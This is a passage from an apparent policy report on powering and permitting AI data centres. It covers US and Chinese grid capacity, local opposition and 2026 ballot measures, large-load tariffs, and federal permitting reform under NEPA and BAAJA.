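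National totals also don't show whether electricity can reach the people who need it. China's lines could carry 370 GW between provinces at the end of 2025, a little under a quarter of peak demand. This is a lot by international standards, but most of the power Shanghai uses on a hot evening still has to come from plants fairly close by. The American grid is more divided, and Goldman found eight of its 13 regions already at or below critical levels of spare capacity. A data centre in Virginia would get little benefit from a surplus in one of the other five.

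### What AI will need from each grid

Forecasts of AI's electricity demand are hard to compare because they differ in whether they report energy or power and in whether they cover all data centres or only AI.

| Forecast | What it covers | As published | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | All US data centres, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 325–580 TWh |
| Anthropic | The US AI industry, 2028 | At least 50 GW | 350 TWh |
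| Morgan Stanley | Power that US data centres will lack through 2028 | 44 GW | 310 TWh |
| NEA | All Chinese computing, 2030 | 800 TWh | 800 TWh |

The conversions from gigawatts assume that data centres draw 80% of their full power on average. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, assumed 50% in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, so its 325–580 TWh corresponds to 74–132 GW of data centres. At 80%, it would correspond to 46–83 GW. AI chips run closer to their limits than ordinary servers do, so the average for the whole industry is probably between 50% and 80% and rising.

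The laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, so its forecast implies growth of 30 to 81 TWh a year. The plants that opened in 2025 could cover even the upper figure if nobody else used more electricity, but BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for only 38% of the growth in American demand between 2024 and 2030.

If developers finish all 86 GW they planned for 2026, about half of it solar and more than a quarter batteries, the expected output is roughly 155 TWh. That would be a big improvement on 2025, but less than the 190 TWh that the new American chips of 2027 would use. Existing gas plants would have to make up the shortfall by running for more hours, which is feasible for most of the year and hardest on summer evenings.

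Anthropic published its 50 GW estimate in *Build AI in America* (2025), which urged the government to speed up permits and grid connections. AI companies have an interest in large estimates. Still, 50 GW no longer looks excessive, given that one year's chips might need 27 GW.

Morgan Stanley's 44 GW is the gap between the power data-centre developers will want and the power they can expect to get. It mostly represents data centres that would open late or not at all, rather than blackouts. Developers can shrink the gap by generating their own electricity or moving to places where the grid has spare capacity. If they did nothing, the missing 44 GW would be enough to run 53 to 88 million H100e (at 1.2 to 2 million per gigawatt), compared with about 36 million in the whole American stock today.

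BloombergNEF forecasts a milder problem, with data centres using almost 7% of American electricity by 2030 and effective shortages only in some regional markets. But Goldman estimates that the share is already about 6%, so a share of 7% in 2030 would require data-centre growth to slow sharply very soon.

Forecasts for China differ even more. The NEA expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6% of national demand, after growing by more than 100 TWh a year. BloombergNEF expects 2% of national demand, or perhaps 270 TWh. According to official data, "internet data services", a narrower category than all computing, used 89 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8% on a year earlier. If that rate continued, this category alone would pass 400 TWh in 2030, so BloombergNEF's figure is probably too low.

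China could meet the demand in the higher forecast. Computing's electricity use would grow by about 500 TWh over five years, which roughly equals the surplus left from the plants China completed in 2025 alone. Over a year, 500 TWh averages 57 GW, well below the 190 GW that China could spare at peak demand. American utilities are telling some developers to wait years for a grid connection, whereas David Fishman, a Shanghai-based consultant at the Lantau Group, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre is "a non-issue in China".

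### The "electron gap"

In an October 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI wrote that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. It called the difference an "electron gap" and urged the United States to build 100 GW a year.

OpenAI's figures were correct. China added eight times as much generating capacity as the US in 2024 and ten times as much in 2025. China still leads after correcting for capacity factors, and it can add a large block of electricity demand much more easily than the US can.

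OpenAI's comparison covers electricity for every purpose, and China's new plants also supply steelworks, air conditioners and electric cars. Vehicle charging and battery swapping used 150 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, considerably more than internet data services did. BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand up to 2030, and even the NEA's forecast implies only about 17%.

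The gap also doesn't measure how much compute either country can run. China's 3.5 to 5 million H100e would need between 2 and 4 GW at the efficiency of American sites, and somewhat more with Huawei's chips. The power plants that China completed in 2025 will generate an average of 115 GW, and doubling that would not give Alibaba or DeepSeek any more chips.

The American electricity shortage has little to do with China. Developers in northern Virginia, for example, are short of electricity because local demand has outgrown the local grid. But Chinese construction shows that a large country can build this quickly if it accepts the cost of idle plants.

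OpenAI's target has the same weakness as the headline comparison, since it doesn't specify which plants to build. A hundred gigawatts of American solar farms would generate about 210 TWh a year, while the same capacity of nuclear plants would generate about 790 TWh. The solar farms would barely power the chips that American companies may receive in 2027, and only if batteries or other plants supplied electricity at night.

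## Winning local approval for a US data centre

A developer that has ordered chips and been promised electricity still needs permission to build a data centre. In most of the United States, a city, township or county grants that permission, and many began refusing it during 2026.

### Who decides

States let local governments divide land into zones and list what owners may build in each. Where the local code already allows data centres, a developer may need only routine site and building permits. But a large AI site can cover hundreds of acres, often of farmland, so many developers have to ask for a rezoning or a conditional-use permit, which allows one project on stated terms. Some also ask a town to annex the land. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer of a 250 MW project withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications, according to Fortune (2026).

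An appointed planning board usually holds the first hearing and makes a recommendation. The elected council or county commission then holds its own hearing and votes. Rezoning changes local law, so elected officials have wide discretion to refuse. In some places residents can collect signatures and force a public vote.

Local governments' powers vary by state. Texas counties have almost no zoning authority, which probably helps explain why CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reported no Texas cancellations linked to local opposition in 2025. Most such cancellations that year were in states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

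### From application to lawsuit

Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) describes the failure of Project Jarvis, a 1 GW data centre planned for old farmland near Port St. Lucie, Florida. The developers applied to change the permitted use of the land and promised up to $13.5 billion of investment. They expected objections, so they offered to build their own water facilities and to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers would not see them. The project lost a key planning board vote in October 2025. The developers withdrew the application in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed state regulation of AI.

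A developer can also challenge a refusal in court. In Saline Township, Michigan, Related Digital asked to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a 1.4 GW site. The township board voted 4–1 against it in September 2025, and the company sued within days. It argued that the township had violated a Michigan law against completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The board settled in October. Related Digital got its site and agreed to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes, to limit noise, and to use a cooling system that recirculates its water. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that they would use the site.

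TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that some other developers are also suing over local bans and restrictions, and have already won cases.

Neighbours also sue, and a court can void an approval long after the vote. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided Prince William County's rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given proper public notice. The county had approved the rezoning 20 months earlier, in December 2023.

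### The votes of 3 November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the breakdown for the other 40:

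| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a rezoning or another binding step towards a data centre | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |

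Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. One of them, in Grove City, requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a public vote before the city can approve a project costing over $450 million on a former industrial site. The city council had been considering an 800 MW campus there, estimated to cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

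*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall chose the side opposed to data centres. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so most of the places that voted had organised opposition. These places are also a tiny fraction of the country's roughly 3,000 counties and 19,000 municipalities, and a developer can look elsewhere.

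Polls suggest that the opposition extends well beyond those towns. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that by August 2026, polls showed 70% opposed to AI data centres in their communities. The TechRadar figure is lower, at 59%. The questions differ, so the exact change is uncertain, but all the 2026 figures show a majority against. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

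### Moratoria

A moratorium stops new approvals for a fixed period while officials write rules. More than 100 local governments had adopted bans or other restrictions by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods.

On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses those that need more than 50 MW while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. The pause is limited to one year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch noted in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state.

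Maine nearly became the first state to pause data centre construction. Its legislature voted for a moratorium until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, even though she wrote that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given the effects of large data centres in other states (quoted by MultiState). Lawmakers of both parties have introduced similar bills elsewhere.

Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now adopt pauses on data centres before anyone has proposed a project. A developer there has nobody to negotiate with until the pause ends.

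### Do data centres raise household bills?

Higher electricity bills are the most common complaint. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Fortune quotes Lorraine McAvoy, a Wake County resident, on the cost of grid improvements: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

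Whether she is right depends on how a utility recovers its costs. State regulators let it collect enough to cover its spending plus a return on what it has invested in plants and lines. They divide that sum among classes of customer, such as households and industry, according to how much electricity each class uses, how much it adds to peak demand and how many customers it has. A large new customer brings revenue and costs, so it can raise or lower other customers' rates.

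A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 TWh a year. A 285 MW data centre running at an average of 80% of full power would buy another 2 TWh a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $600 million | 10 TWh | 6.0 cents |
| It mostly uses spare capacity | $660 million | 12 TWh | 5.5 cents |
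| It needs new plants and lines | $780 million | 12 TWh | 6.5 cents |
| The utility builds them, but the data centre never opens | $780 million | 10 TWh | 7.8 cents |

Other customers gain if the data centre adds less than $120 million a year to fixed costs and lose if it adds more, assuming everyone pays the same average rate.

There is evidence for both outcomes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, which fits the second row of the table. But the data end before most of the AI boom, and much of the grid has since lost its spare capacity. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislative audit commission concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their share of costs under existing rates. The commission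 also estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

The increase has already happened in PJM's territory, through PJM auctions that retail rates don't control. Power plants in these auctions promise to be available at times of peak demand, and every winning plant generally gets the price of the most expensive one needed. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 for the year starting in June 2025. A household that draws 2 kW at the peak would pay about $15 a month more if its supplier passed on the full increase. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres. Plant closures and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

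The complaint is therefore well founded in PJM and other places where supply is tight, but weaker where a utility has spare capacity. Much of the recent rise in American bills has other causes, such as storm damage, wildfire prevention and the replacement of old lines, so stopping data centres would not bring bills back to their old level.

### Special rates for large users

Regulators' main response is the large-load tariff, which sets separate prices and contract terms for very big customers. Ohio approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. A new data centre above 25 MW has to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signs up for, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW still pays for 85 MW. The company also has to show that it can afford the project, and it has to pay an exit fee if it leaves early.

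These terms address the worst case in the table, where other customers pay for equipment that nobody uses. They also deter speculative requests. After the tariff took effect, the data-centre capacity developers were seeking from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

South Dakota's governor signed two laws in March 2026 that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. New York's plan would make the biggest developers contribute to grid upgrades.

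A tariff of this kind does little to limit auction prices. If a new data centre uses up scarce generating capacity, everyone in the region pays more for power from existing plants, even if the utility has divided the cost of its own wires fairly. Preventing that requires new supply, or data centres that cut their use at peak times.

Developers can afford strict terms. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that, over the life of a typical 100 MW American data centre, doubling the electricity price would cost the owner $441 million and opening a year late would cost $543 million. By those figures, an owner would gain by paying twice as much for power to open a year sooner. The model rests on many contestable assumptions, as Phillips-Robins and his colleagues acknowledge, but a fair tariff would make a serious project unprofitable only if the price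 of electricity mattered far more than they estimate.

### Water, noise and air pollution

Some data centres cool their chips by evaporating water. Others recirculate the same water, which saves most of it but usually takes more electricity. Berkeley Lab estimated that all American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. That is roughly 0.1% of the country's public water supply, but one site that uses a million gallons a day can strain a small town's system, especially in a dry summer.

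Cooling fans and generators make noise and may run at night near houses. Local rules can limit the noise at the property line. Air pollution comes mainly from diesel backup generators and gas turbines that some developers install on site. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's data centre, and Mahoney traces much of the current movement to that dispute. Davis calls the choice of sites "an environmental justice issue" because he thinks companies pick marginalised and mostly Black communities. Many opponents also want a say in whether a data centre is built at all, and engineering changes don't address that demand.

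### What has won approval

Supporters say data centres bring growth, jobs and tax revenue (Scott 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*). The tax argument is usually stronger than the jobs argument, since a finished data centre employs few people for its size, but many states weaken it by exempting the servers from sales tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value typical state tax incentives at $338 million for their 100 MW site. A developer that gave up these incentives in return for opening a year earlier would still be about $200 million better off.

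Companies have begun to offer communities more. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft told investors that "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" could delay its projects. In January 2026 the company promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres and to stop asking for local property-tax cuts. President Trump has defended the industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). In March his administration had the largest AI companies sign a pledge to pay for the power supply and grid upgrades they need. State regulators set retail rates, so the pledge protects households only where regulators write it into a tariff.

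There is little evidence on which concessions work. Saline Township's settlement included money, noise limits and low water use, but the township also faced a lawsuit. Project Jarvis failed despite offering its own water supply and buildings hidden from view. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to a site's size, a year's delay would have cost the Saline project about $7.6 billion, more than 500 times what the developer paid locally. So developers have room to offer much more, including direct cuts to residents' bills. Secrecy may undo some of the benefit of concessions. The climate company Relae, which tracks cancellations, lists lack of transparency among the reasons communities turn against projects.

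Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer faster reviews to developers who meet set conditions, such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements. Residents would know what benefits to expect, and developers would get the speed they value most. The scheme would be hard to introduce in a town that has just voted for a ban.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

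Published counts differ by a factor of two or more, largely because some include delayed projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, from the research firm 10a Labs, counts projects "blocked or delayed" by local opposition. Heatmap counts only cancellations, using press accounts, public records and project announcements. Relae's figures also cover only cancellations. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) report them.

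| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–March | Cancelled | 20 | $42 billion |
| TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), citing Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren, citing Relae | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
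| Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) | July–September | Cancelled | Not stated | $130 billion |

Of Relae's 16 cancellations, seven followed formal denials, four followed zoning bans and five were withdrawals by developers. There were seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025.

It is difficult to establish why a project was delayed or withdrawn. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) examined an early Data Center Watch report and found that ordinary permitting had delayed many of the listed projects. It also found that local groups had not opposed several of the large ones, and that in those cases the company had withdrawn one proposal and filed a similar one nearby. Heatmap's figures could instead be too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

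Heatmap's total for the first nine months of 2026 is $260 billion. Its first-quarter cancellations averaged about $12 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion for a data centre without its chips and servers. Most announced values therefore probably exclude the chips. At $12 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion is about 22 GW. If the values included chips, at $44 billion per gigawatt, it would be only 6 GW.

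Even the higher figure would have little effect on the 27 GW that American companies may need for their new chips in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American projects take an average of 24 months from approval to running chips, so most of the projects cancelled in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. Some would never have found customers or power, and others will move to new sites. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported in October that construction starts were still rising fast.

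Moving a project to avoid local opposition works only while other places still allow data centres. Texas had no cancellations from local opposition in 2025, but by October 2026 Heatmap listed it among the states where a moratorium had stalled projects.

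## Obtaining state and federal permits

Once a local vote has approved the site for a data centre, the developer needs permits for the project's effects on air, water and wildlife. Whoever builds its power plant and power lines needs permits for those too. State agencies grant most of these permits. Federal agencies get involved mainly when a project uses federal land, fills wetlands or depends on an interstate pipeline.

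President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, changing the federal permitting rules. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes it as the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The act should help many power projects, but it does much less for a data centre on private land, which may need no major federal approval.

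### The permits in order

| Approval | What triggers it | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State siting certificate | A large power plant or power line | State utility commission or siting board | About a year for a plant, often several for a long line |
| Air construction permit | Generators or turbines that pollute | Usually a state or local air agency | A few months, or 12–18 months for a major source |
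| Air operating permit | A major source of pollution | The same agency | Usually applied for after start-up |
| Wetland permit | Filling federally protected wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | Months, or a year or more for a large project |
| Endangered-species consultation | A federal decision that may affect a protected species | The deciding agency, with a federal wildlife agency | Up to 135 days once the paperwork is complete |
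| Historic-site consultation | A federal decision that may affect a historic site | The deciding agency, after consulting state and tribal officials | Months |
| Environmental review under NEPA | A "major federal action" | The federal agency making the decision | Weeks to several years |

A developer can pursue most of these permits at the same time, so the slowest one usually determines when construction starts. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports that American approvals can take years, while a typical construction permit in China takes three to six months.

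States rarely have a siting process for data centres, but most have one for large power plants and transmission lines. Ohio's siting board, for example, reviews power plants of 50 MW or more. Long transmission lines are the hardest to permit, because a line across three states generally needs approval from all three, and a state that gets no power from the line has little reason to agree. Anthropic reports that new transmission projects since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average to complete.

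Some states, including California and New York, have their own environmental review laws. These can apply to a city's zoning decision, so a private site there may need a long review even if no federal agency is involved.

**Air permits.** The Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction starts on a new source of pollution. The process is much slower for a "major" source. In areas with clean air, that generally means one that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some kinds of plant. The developer of a major source has to model its effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls. Areas with dirty air have lower thresholds and stricter requirements.

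Backup generators alone can make a data centre a major source. A 2.5 MW diesel generator that meets a common federal standard can emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Regulators usually assume that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year, which gives 8.8 tons a year. Twenty-nine of these generators would exceed the 250-ton threshold, and a gigawatt site could need hundreds. Developers often avoid major-source status by accepting a legal limit on running hours. At 50 hours a year, the same site could have more than 280 generators and remain a minor source. Developers can't use such a limit for a gas plant that runs all year, and one big enough for a gigawatt site would almost always be a major source.

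**Wetland permits.** A developer that wants to fill a protected wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act. Small projects can use a "nationwide" permit, a standing approval for a category of work. The one for commercial buildings covers up to half an acre of wetland. Anything larger needs an individual permit, and the applicant must show that no practical alternative would do less damage. In 2002 the economists David Sunding and David Zilberman found that applicants spent an average of 788 days on an individual permit, including preparation, and 313 days on a nationwide one. The Supreme Court has since reduced the area of wetland the law protects.

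**Species and historic sites.** Before a federal agency approves a project, it has to consult wildlife officials if the project may harm a protected species, and it has to consider effects on historic places. Neither requirement applies without a federal decision. Killing a protected animal is still illegal on private land, though, and a developer that expects to do so needs a federal permit.

An individual wetland permit often triggers the other federal requirements, so a developer with 300 acres of farmland and two acres of wetland can save a lot of time by moving a planned building off the wetland.

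### When NEPA applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding whether to take them. It does not forbid harmful projects, so an agency can approve a pipeline even after finding that it will damage a river.

NEPA has three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that an agency has already found to have little environmental effect, and can take days or weeks. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects may be significant. If they may be, the agency writes a longer environmental impact statement. About 95% of NEPA decisions are categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% are impact statements, although the largest energy projects are more likely to need one.

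Many data centres on private land never trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A company that buys farmland, gets its electricity from a utility and obtains an air permit from the state needs no federal decision. An air permit issued by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't trigger review either, because Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA in 1974.

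A data centre's power supply is more likely to need a federal review than the data centre itself. Interstate gas pipelines need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, nuclear plants need a federal licence, and power lines in the West often cross federal land. A data centre that depends on a new pipeline has to wait for the pipeline's review, even if its own site doesn't need one. Leasing federal land for the data centre usually triggers a NEPA review too.

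TechInformed cites a White House finding that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, and that a quarter took more than six. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment, though agencies could extend them. The 4.5-year average, still widely quoted, is a poor forecast for a review that starts now.

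### Lawsuits after the review

Until this month, opponents generally had six years to sue over a completed NEPA review. A court that found a flaw could cancel the project's approval while the agency redid its work, and construction might then stop with half the buildings up.

In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, studied NEPA cases that had reached the federal appeals courts. On average, 4.2 years passed between the permit and the end of the case, and agencies won about 80% of the time. Because the study covered only appealed cases, the average NEPA lawsuit is probably shorter.

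A one-in-five chance of losing a lawsuit and having to stop work for a year would have an expected cost of about $1.1 billion for a 1 GW site, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of delay. Lenders may refuse to finance a project until the risk has passed. Agencies also write longer reviews to protect themselves in court, which slows projects that nobody intended to challenge.

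### Federal sites and the two executive orders

President Biden's order of 14 January 2025 told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each for large AI data centres. It aimed to have construction start by January 2026 and the sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Developers would have to match their electricity use with new clean power and meet security requirements.

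Anthropic argues that leasing federal land lets developers avoid state and local zoning, which it considers among the most burdensome steps. But the developer may then need a NEPA review that it would have avoided on private land. To shorten that review, Anthropic suggests a single "programmatic" review of the effects that data centres have in common, so that each project has to study only the effects particular to its site.

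President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and issued one of his own. It kept the plan to use federal land but dropped the clean-power requirement and set no comparable security conditions for AI companies. It covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with their power plants and lines, and it made several changes:

- Agencies are to identify and create categorical exclusions for such projects.
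- Federal loans and grants that pay for less than half of a project presumptively do not trigger NEPA.
- Projects can join FAST-41, a programme from 2015 in which agencies agree on a joint permitting schedule and publish their progress.
- The EPA and the Army Corps are to look for ways to simplify air and water permits.

The next day the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Under Biden's schedule, the government should have picked developers by then. In January 2026 the Army Corps reissued its nationwide wetland permits and named data centres among the commercial projects that could use one. The Corps kept the half-acre limit, so the permits help a large campus only if it can avoid nearly all the wetland on its site.

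FAST-41 has a similar weakness. Its public schedule makes it harder for an agency to delay an application, but it cannot require a utility commission or a county to approve a project. FAST-41 also does not help projects that need no federal permit.

### Changes to air permitting

Air permits matter more than NEPA for most private sites, since nearly every large data centre has generators. In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would let companies start building the parts of a project that emit nothing, such as foundations and walls, before they have an air permit. It planned to propose a rule in 2026. If the permit takes a year, a developer could use much of that time for construction. But the agency could refuse the permit or demand a different design after the developer has poured the concrete. A court might also read the Clean Air Act's ban on early construction more strictly than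 the EPA does.

On 11 December 2025 the EPA opened a web page that collects its guidance, modelling tools and past letters on air permits for data centres, as TechInformed reports. The page may save applicants some legal work but doesn't change the standards they have to meet.

### The Seven County ruling

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The federal review was about 3,600 pages long. A lower court had still thrown out the approval, partly because the agency had not fully studied the effects of more oil drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other.

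All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. They held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to cover. The ruling also allowed courts to leave an approval in place even if the review was flawed. An agency that approves a pipeline serving a data centre can now more easily defend a review that leaves out the gas wells, and perhaps the data centre.

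The ruling still binds every federal court. It made NEPA suits harder to win but did not shorten the deadline for filing them.

### From the SPEED Act to BAAJA

The House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196. The bill would have cut the time to sue to 150 days. According to the America First Policy Institute, which supported the bill, federal funding alone would no longer have triggered NEPA, and agencies could have relied on the research available when a developer applied. The Senate never passed it. A narrower bill, the Protect American AI Act, would have given opponents of a data centre's federal permits 90 days to sue, according to text from the House Judiciary Committee (2026). The committee postponed a vote on it in March (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel*, 2026).

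BAAJA took over many of the SPEED Act's ideas and added changes to transmission policy. Four senators, two from each party, introduced it on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November and the House 249–176 on 1 December, as Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports. Its main changes to NEPA concern the courts:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue instead of six years.
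- Only people or groups that commented during the public comment period can sue.
- Cases start in a federal appeals court, which removes one round of litigation.
- A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back to the agency, and the approval stays in force in the meantime.

The 150-day limit may matter least, although it has attracted the most attention. David Bookbinder, a lawyer who opposed the bill, notes that opponents who have followed a review already try to sue quickly (Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*). Leaving the approval in force is the bigger change, because a developer can keep building even after losing in court.

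The law also reduces the number of reviews. More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, from a group that campaigned against it, counts 15 kinds of federal action that never need a review, including some gas pipeline work. When a review is required, agencies must drop alternatives that don't meet the developer's goals and need not consider research published after the review begins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the bill as introduced also allowed an agency to combine several categorical exclusions for one project or rely on an equivalent state or tribal review.

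Two further changes protect permits after agencies have issued them. Nationwide wetland permits will last ten years instead of five. Once a private project has all its federal permits, an agency generally cannot revoke or substantially change them. The six exceptions include fraud and serious violations by the permit holder. If an agency interferes in bad faith, the government has to pay 25–50% of what the developer spent on development and construction. For a 1 GW data centre that cost $14 billion before chips, the payment would be $3.5 to $7 billion.

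Renewable-energy groups and many Democrats wanted this protection because the Trump administration had obstructed renewable projects, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). The law also gives the federal government more power to approve certain interstate power lines and requires data centres to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

BAAJA is too new to have produced results. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and nobody yet knows how strictly judges will interpret the new limits. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects two claims made during the debate: opponents' claim that the bill was a gift to the data-centre industry, and some supporters' claim that it would not help data centres at all. A data centre with a large gas pipeline or a federal lease could gain a good deal. One on private land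 with a utility connection would gain mainly if the utility could build power lines sooner.

### Trading faster permits for security

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where developers could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. That is about four times the size of the largest site operating in November 2026. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments.

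The argument for giving secure labs faster access to power is that competition leads companies to spend too little on security. A lab that spends a year hardening its systems may lose customers to a rival that didn't, while the whole country shares the harm if someone steals a model. Faster access to power would compensate the lab for that risk. Security also affects how much a compute lead is worth. A thief needs enough compute to run a stolen model but not to train one, so a single theft could erase the US lead of six to nine months in models.

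The Institute for Progress criticised Biden's order for allowing only clean power, lacking a full plan to speed up permits and setting security standards too low. Trump's order at least partly addressed the first two complaints but did nothing comparable about the third, so the government began offering faster permits without getting better security in return.

BAAJA makes the trade harder because every developer now gets the new protection from lawsuits without promising anything. A company that builds on private land may also never have needed a federal permit. The government's best remaining offer is probably its land. Local opposition grew during 2026, so a site outside a county zoning board's authority is worth more than it was when the institute made its proposal. If a zone allowed a 5 GW site to open a year earlier, the benefit would be about $27 billion by the cost-of-delay estimate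 above, which could pay for a lot of security.

A lease is also a good place to set such conditions, because the Energy Department, as landlord, could require inspections at Oak Ridge or Paducah without a new law. It would still have to be willing to enforce the terms. Shutting a 5 GW site over a security failure would cut American compute, so officials would be reluctant to do it, and the company would know that.

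The institute's plan to use the Defense Production Act is less convincing as a way to speed up permits. The act lets the president put some orders ahead of others, which could help a zone obtain turbines, but it does not clearly allow him to set aside environmental laws.

### Environmental and legal objections

More than 50 scholars and practitioners of environmental law urged senators to reject BAAJA (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). One of their main complaints is that people can now prove an agency broke the law and still get no useful remedy. For example, a developer may have filled a wetland by the time the agency corrects its study.

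Supporters can reply that NEPA only requires a study, so if an agency would approve the same project after more paperwork, stopping construction adds cost without protecting anything. This is a good answer when a review has a minor omission. It is much weaker when a proper study would have led to a power line being routed away from a nesting site, since nobody will move the line once it is built.

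The critics also object to what they call "forever permits". Bookbinder argued in October that companies with a federal permit would be almost completely beyond the reach of the law. That claim looks overstated for the version Congress passed, which has exceptions for violations, fraud and court orders. But agencies would be unable to tighten a permit after learning of new harm, which is a real drawback. The clause that would protect a wind farm from a hostile president would also prevent a later president from setting stricter limits on a polluting gas plant.

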